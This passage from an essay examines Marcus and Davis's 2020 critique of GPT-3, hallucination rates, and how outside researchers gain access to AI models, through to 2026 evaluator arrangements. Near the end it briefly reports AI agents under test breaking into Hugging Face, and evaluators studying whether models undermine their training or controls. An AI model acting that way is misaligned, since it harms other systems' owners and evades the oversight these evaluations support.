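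Epoch AI also warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to check. Many of the 2020 prompts set such tasks. For example, Marcus and Davis had to judge for themselves whether a diner would ask a neighbor for a spoon. Because a computer can check a sum, high scores in mathematics are only indirect evidence about everyday common sense.

Davis has kept testing newer models, but mostly on other tasks. The titles listed after 2022 in his *Reports on Informal Experiments* are about mathematics, science, verse and generated images. In July 2025 he tried three versions of ChatGPT on 20 problems from high school and early college mathematics, and reran experiments on pictures of objects and bodies with unusual parts. Marcus and Davis's joint article of December 2024 refers to generative AI's "persistent trouble with compositionality and parts", meaning how the pieces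 of a thing fit together. Alexander had predicted in *My Bet* that critics would move on to new tasks as models mastered the old ones. Davis's later tests look like an example, though anyone whose job is to find a model's limits would also have to move on to new tasks.

The complaint about trust has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now measures how often models fake an answer, as Summers-Stay's improv actor does. To get its hallucination rate, the firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In September 2026 the firm reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

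The 51% is a share of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. If it failed on 40 questions out of 100, it would have given about 20 wrong answers and declined to guess on the other 20. The test also uses difficult factual questions, so we can infer little from the figure about grape juice. But when asked for a fact it doesn't have, Astra is still about as likely to invent an answer as to decline to guess.

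## Did OpenAI refuse them access, and who gets access now?

Marcus and Davis's complaint about access could be fair even if they were wrong about GPT-3. In the article, they wrote that OpenAI "put us off indefinitely despite repeated requests", but on the web page that lists their tests, they wrote that the company "refused to give us access".

The evidence better supports the first version. In 2022 Marcus published the reply he and Davis received when they asked for access in 2020. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI would "definitely make sure to invite you" and even give them "special priority", since fair criticism helps drive progress, but that it would take some time. According to Marcus, they got no other answer and were never invited.

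In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped its waiting list, crediting better safeguards. Marcus and Davis could then sign up like anybody else, 15 months after their article. Brockman had earlier agreed to give them access but, on Marcus's account, did nothing about it. That differs from a decision by OpenAI to refuse them, although for someone who wants to run tests, waiting 15 months for promised access is much the same as being refused.

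### The charge and OpenAI's reasons

Marcus and Davis called OpenAI's lack of openness "a serious breach of scientific ethics" and a distortion of the goals of the nonprofit that oversaw the company. They added that OpenAI had meanwhile given the media wide access.

Outsiders used GPT-3 through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to the model on OpenAI's computers and returns the continuations. OpenAI (2020) launched the API in June 2020 as a private trial, explaining that it couldn't anticipate every consequence of the technology and was still building tools to control the output. It preferred an API to a downloadable model partly for the income and partly because it could cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment or spam.

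The launch post invited people to request access for several purposes, including to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology", which fairly describes what Marcus and Davis wanted to do. But there were few places for academics. In the version of the post dated September 18, four weeks after the article, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers", already had tens of thousands of applicants, and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation. This was general policy, not an answer to Marcus and Davis, though Brockman was one of the post's three authors.

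OpenAI did not simply work through a queue, although the number of applicants could by itself explain a long wait. Toby Shevlane interviewed AI researchers for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. According to the thesis, one researcher complained on Twitter about having no access when everybody else there seemed to have it, and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for providing it. Shevlane got access after asking someone at the company for an interview. So personal contact could be enough, and Marcus and Davis had a written promise from Brockman. OpenAI's worries about misuse don't explain their wait very well either, because two well-known academics who wanted to test the model were unlikely to use it for spam.

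There is little evidence that OpenAI was keeping critics out. Shevlane lists studies that outsiders carried out through the API. One of them, from January 2021, during the private trial, found that GPT-3 reproduced anti-Muslim bias. OpenAI also gave priority to fairness research, which was likely to produce unflattering results.

The ethical charge is stronger when made on behalf of researchers in general. AI researchers expect anyone who publishes a paper to share the software behind it, so others can check that it performs as described. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, when most scientists who might have wanted to check the model could not. Brockman had promised Marcus and Davis access, but they otherwise had no better claim to it than many other applicants.

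### What testing through someone else cost

In the article, Marcus and Davis wrote that because of OpenAI's decision, they had fewer tests and less time than they wanted, so they might have missed more serious problems. Marcus later explained that they were relying on "the kindness of strangers" and didn't feel comfortable asking for too much. He compared this to a game of 20 questions, saying they could get a pretty good hunch but couldn't be sure that any particular example was solid.

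A rough calculation supports him. If a tester runs a prompt once at a temperature of 0.7 and GPT-3 fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that GPT-3 fails that prompt at least 5% of the time. If it fails 20 times in a row, the tester can say at least 86%. Summers-Stay tried roughly 75 prompts at 0.7, so running each one 20 times would have taken about 1,500 runs. That is a lot to ask of a colleague, but someone with API access could do it with a short program.

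Lack of access doesn't fully explain the limited testing, though. Summers-Stay reran some prompts after typing errors and tried variations on others, so some follow-up was possible. In June 2022, when GPT-3 was open to everyone, Davis and Marcus could have repeated their 80 prompts themselves to rule out bad luck, but they ran each one only once, while noting that repeated runs would give varying results.

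Marcus and Davis had the same trouble in 2022 with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's model for making images from written descriptions. Marcus reminded Brockman of the broken promise and publicly asked for access, but says he got no reply. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, shared access with them instead. They didn't want to impose, so they ran only 14 tests, and published all the results. Fourteen tests are too few to show how often the model fails. Even if DALL-E 2 had passed them all, its true failure rate could have been as high as 19%. Marcus pointed out that other people with access, including Scott Alexander, had found similar problems. He had also asked a Google researcher for access to Imagen, Google's image model, and heard nothing.

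### Other researchers' complaints

In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3, which let it work with the model directly while everyone else had to use the API. Mark Riedl, a researcher at Georgia Tech, responded in *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*, published in The Gradient. Riedl argued that if better AI comes from larger models, OpenAI becomes "a gatekeeper of who can have good AI and who cannot". Riedl also asked what principles the company would use to choose its users, and whether academics could afford to be among them. Anyone could download earlier models such as GPT-2 and keep them, but OpenAI could turn off the API at any time.

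On a Monday in 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, its model for writing computer code, by Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts, probably an underestimate of how many had used it. If researchers repeat one of those experiments on a newer model and get a different result, they can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. After the criticism, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex for a limited period if they filled out a form and the company approved them. People who wanted to check a published result therefore needed OpenAI's approval, much as Marcus and Davis had in 2020.

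Shevlane was more positive about the API. An interviewee at OpenAI said that more than 15 universities were using it four months into the trial, and that users had got much better computer code out of GPT-3 than the company's own staff had. One group of researchers argued that GPT-3 succeeded at learning from a few examples only because people had already experimented with different prompts. Marcus and Davis made a similar argument in their reply to the defenders.

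But even researchers with API access met limits. One university researcher said a student had to ration experiments to stay within a monthly quota. Researchers also couldn't inspect the numbers inside the model, compare versions from different stages of training, or search the training text. One interviewee asked Shevlane how, without that text, anyone could be sure that an impressive answer wasn't already somewhere on the internet. Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 stitches together variations on text it has seen is hard to check for the same reason. A place in the private trial would have let them generate many more continuations, but not search the training text for the phrases behind "You are now dead."

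### Proposed remedies

Many researchers favor structured access, in which a company keeps control of the model but lets outsiders study it more closely than an ordinary customer can. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- At the first, testers can send prompts and read the output, but learn very little else about the model.
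- At the second, they also get some view of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about how the company built and tested it.
- At the third, they can examine the whole model and train it further, with comprehensive information.

The levels are meant to fill a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but it doesn't define these phrases in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each phrase, though this is their own interpretation and they expect the standards to change. They treat how long evaluators have access separately, and note that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

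Developers have reasons to limit the deeper kinds of access. Testers could use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, or reveal one company's methods to another. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements.

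Most of these reasons are weak when applied to the first level of access, which is what Marcus and Davis requested. They wanted to send prompts to a model that OpenAI had already announced and journalists were already using.

Another proposal is legal protection for people who test models in good faith. A company would promise not to sue or ban researchers who break its terms of use solely to find and report faults. This would help critics who already have an account, but Marcus and Davis didn't have one in 2020.

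### Access in late 2026

Some outside testers now get far more access to models than anyone outside OpenAI had to GPT-3 in 2020, but companies still decide whether to grant it, even to governments. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release, although similar American organizations had it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The article, which cites the Financial Times, gives no confirmed reason.

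Two weeks later, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). So the developer's own government may also have a say in who tests a model. The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic had not shut it out permanently.

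In October Anthropic went much further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead it shows the material to evaluators, who report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who are experts and hold no shares in the company, but it chooses them itself. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. However, it can require METR to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

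Anthropic used that power to redact in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take its word for much of the evidence. Marcus and Davis saw very little of GPT-3, but they published every continuation, so any reader could count the verdicts and disagree with them.

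Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the arrangement as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the program fell short.

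The assignments are fairly narrow. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI to review the company's own tests for behavior such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Six Apollo Research staff have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo also secured the right to publicly disclose the conditions and limits of its work, which should make it harder for OpenAI to restrict the assessors quietly.

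Ordinary API access would not be enough for this kind of work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, so the companies will presumably choose these auditors too.

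An uninvited critic could repeat the 2020 tests much more easily today. Anyone in a supported country can pay for an account, run the same prompt hundreds of times on a newly released model, and publish the results without asking the company. But this works only for models on general sale. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so a critic who doubted claims about it would need a colleague with access, as Marcus and Davis did.
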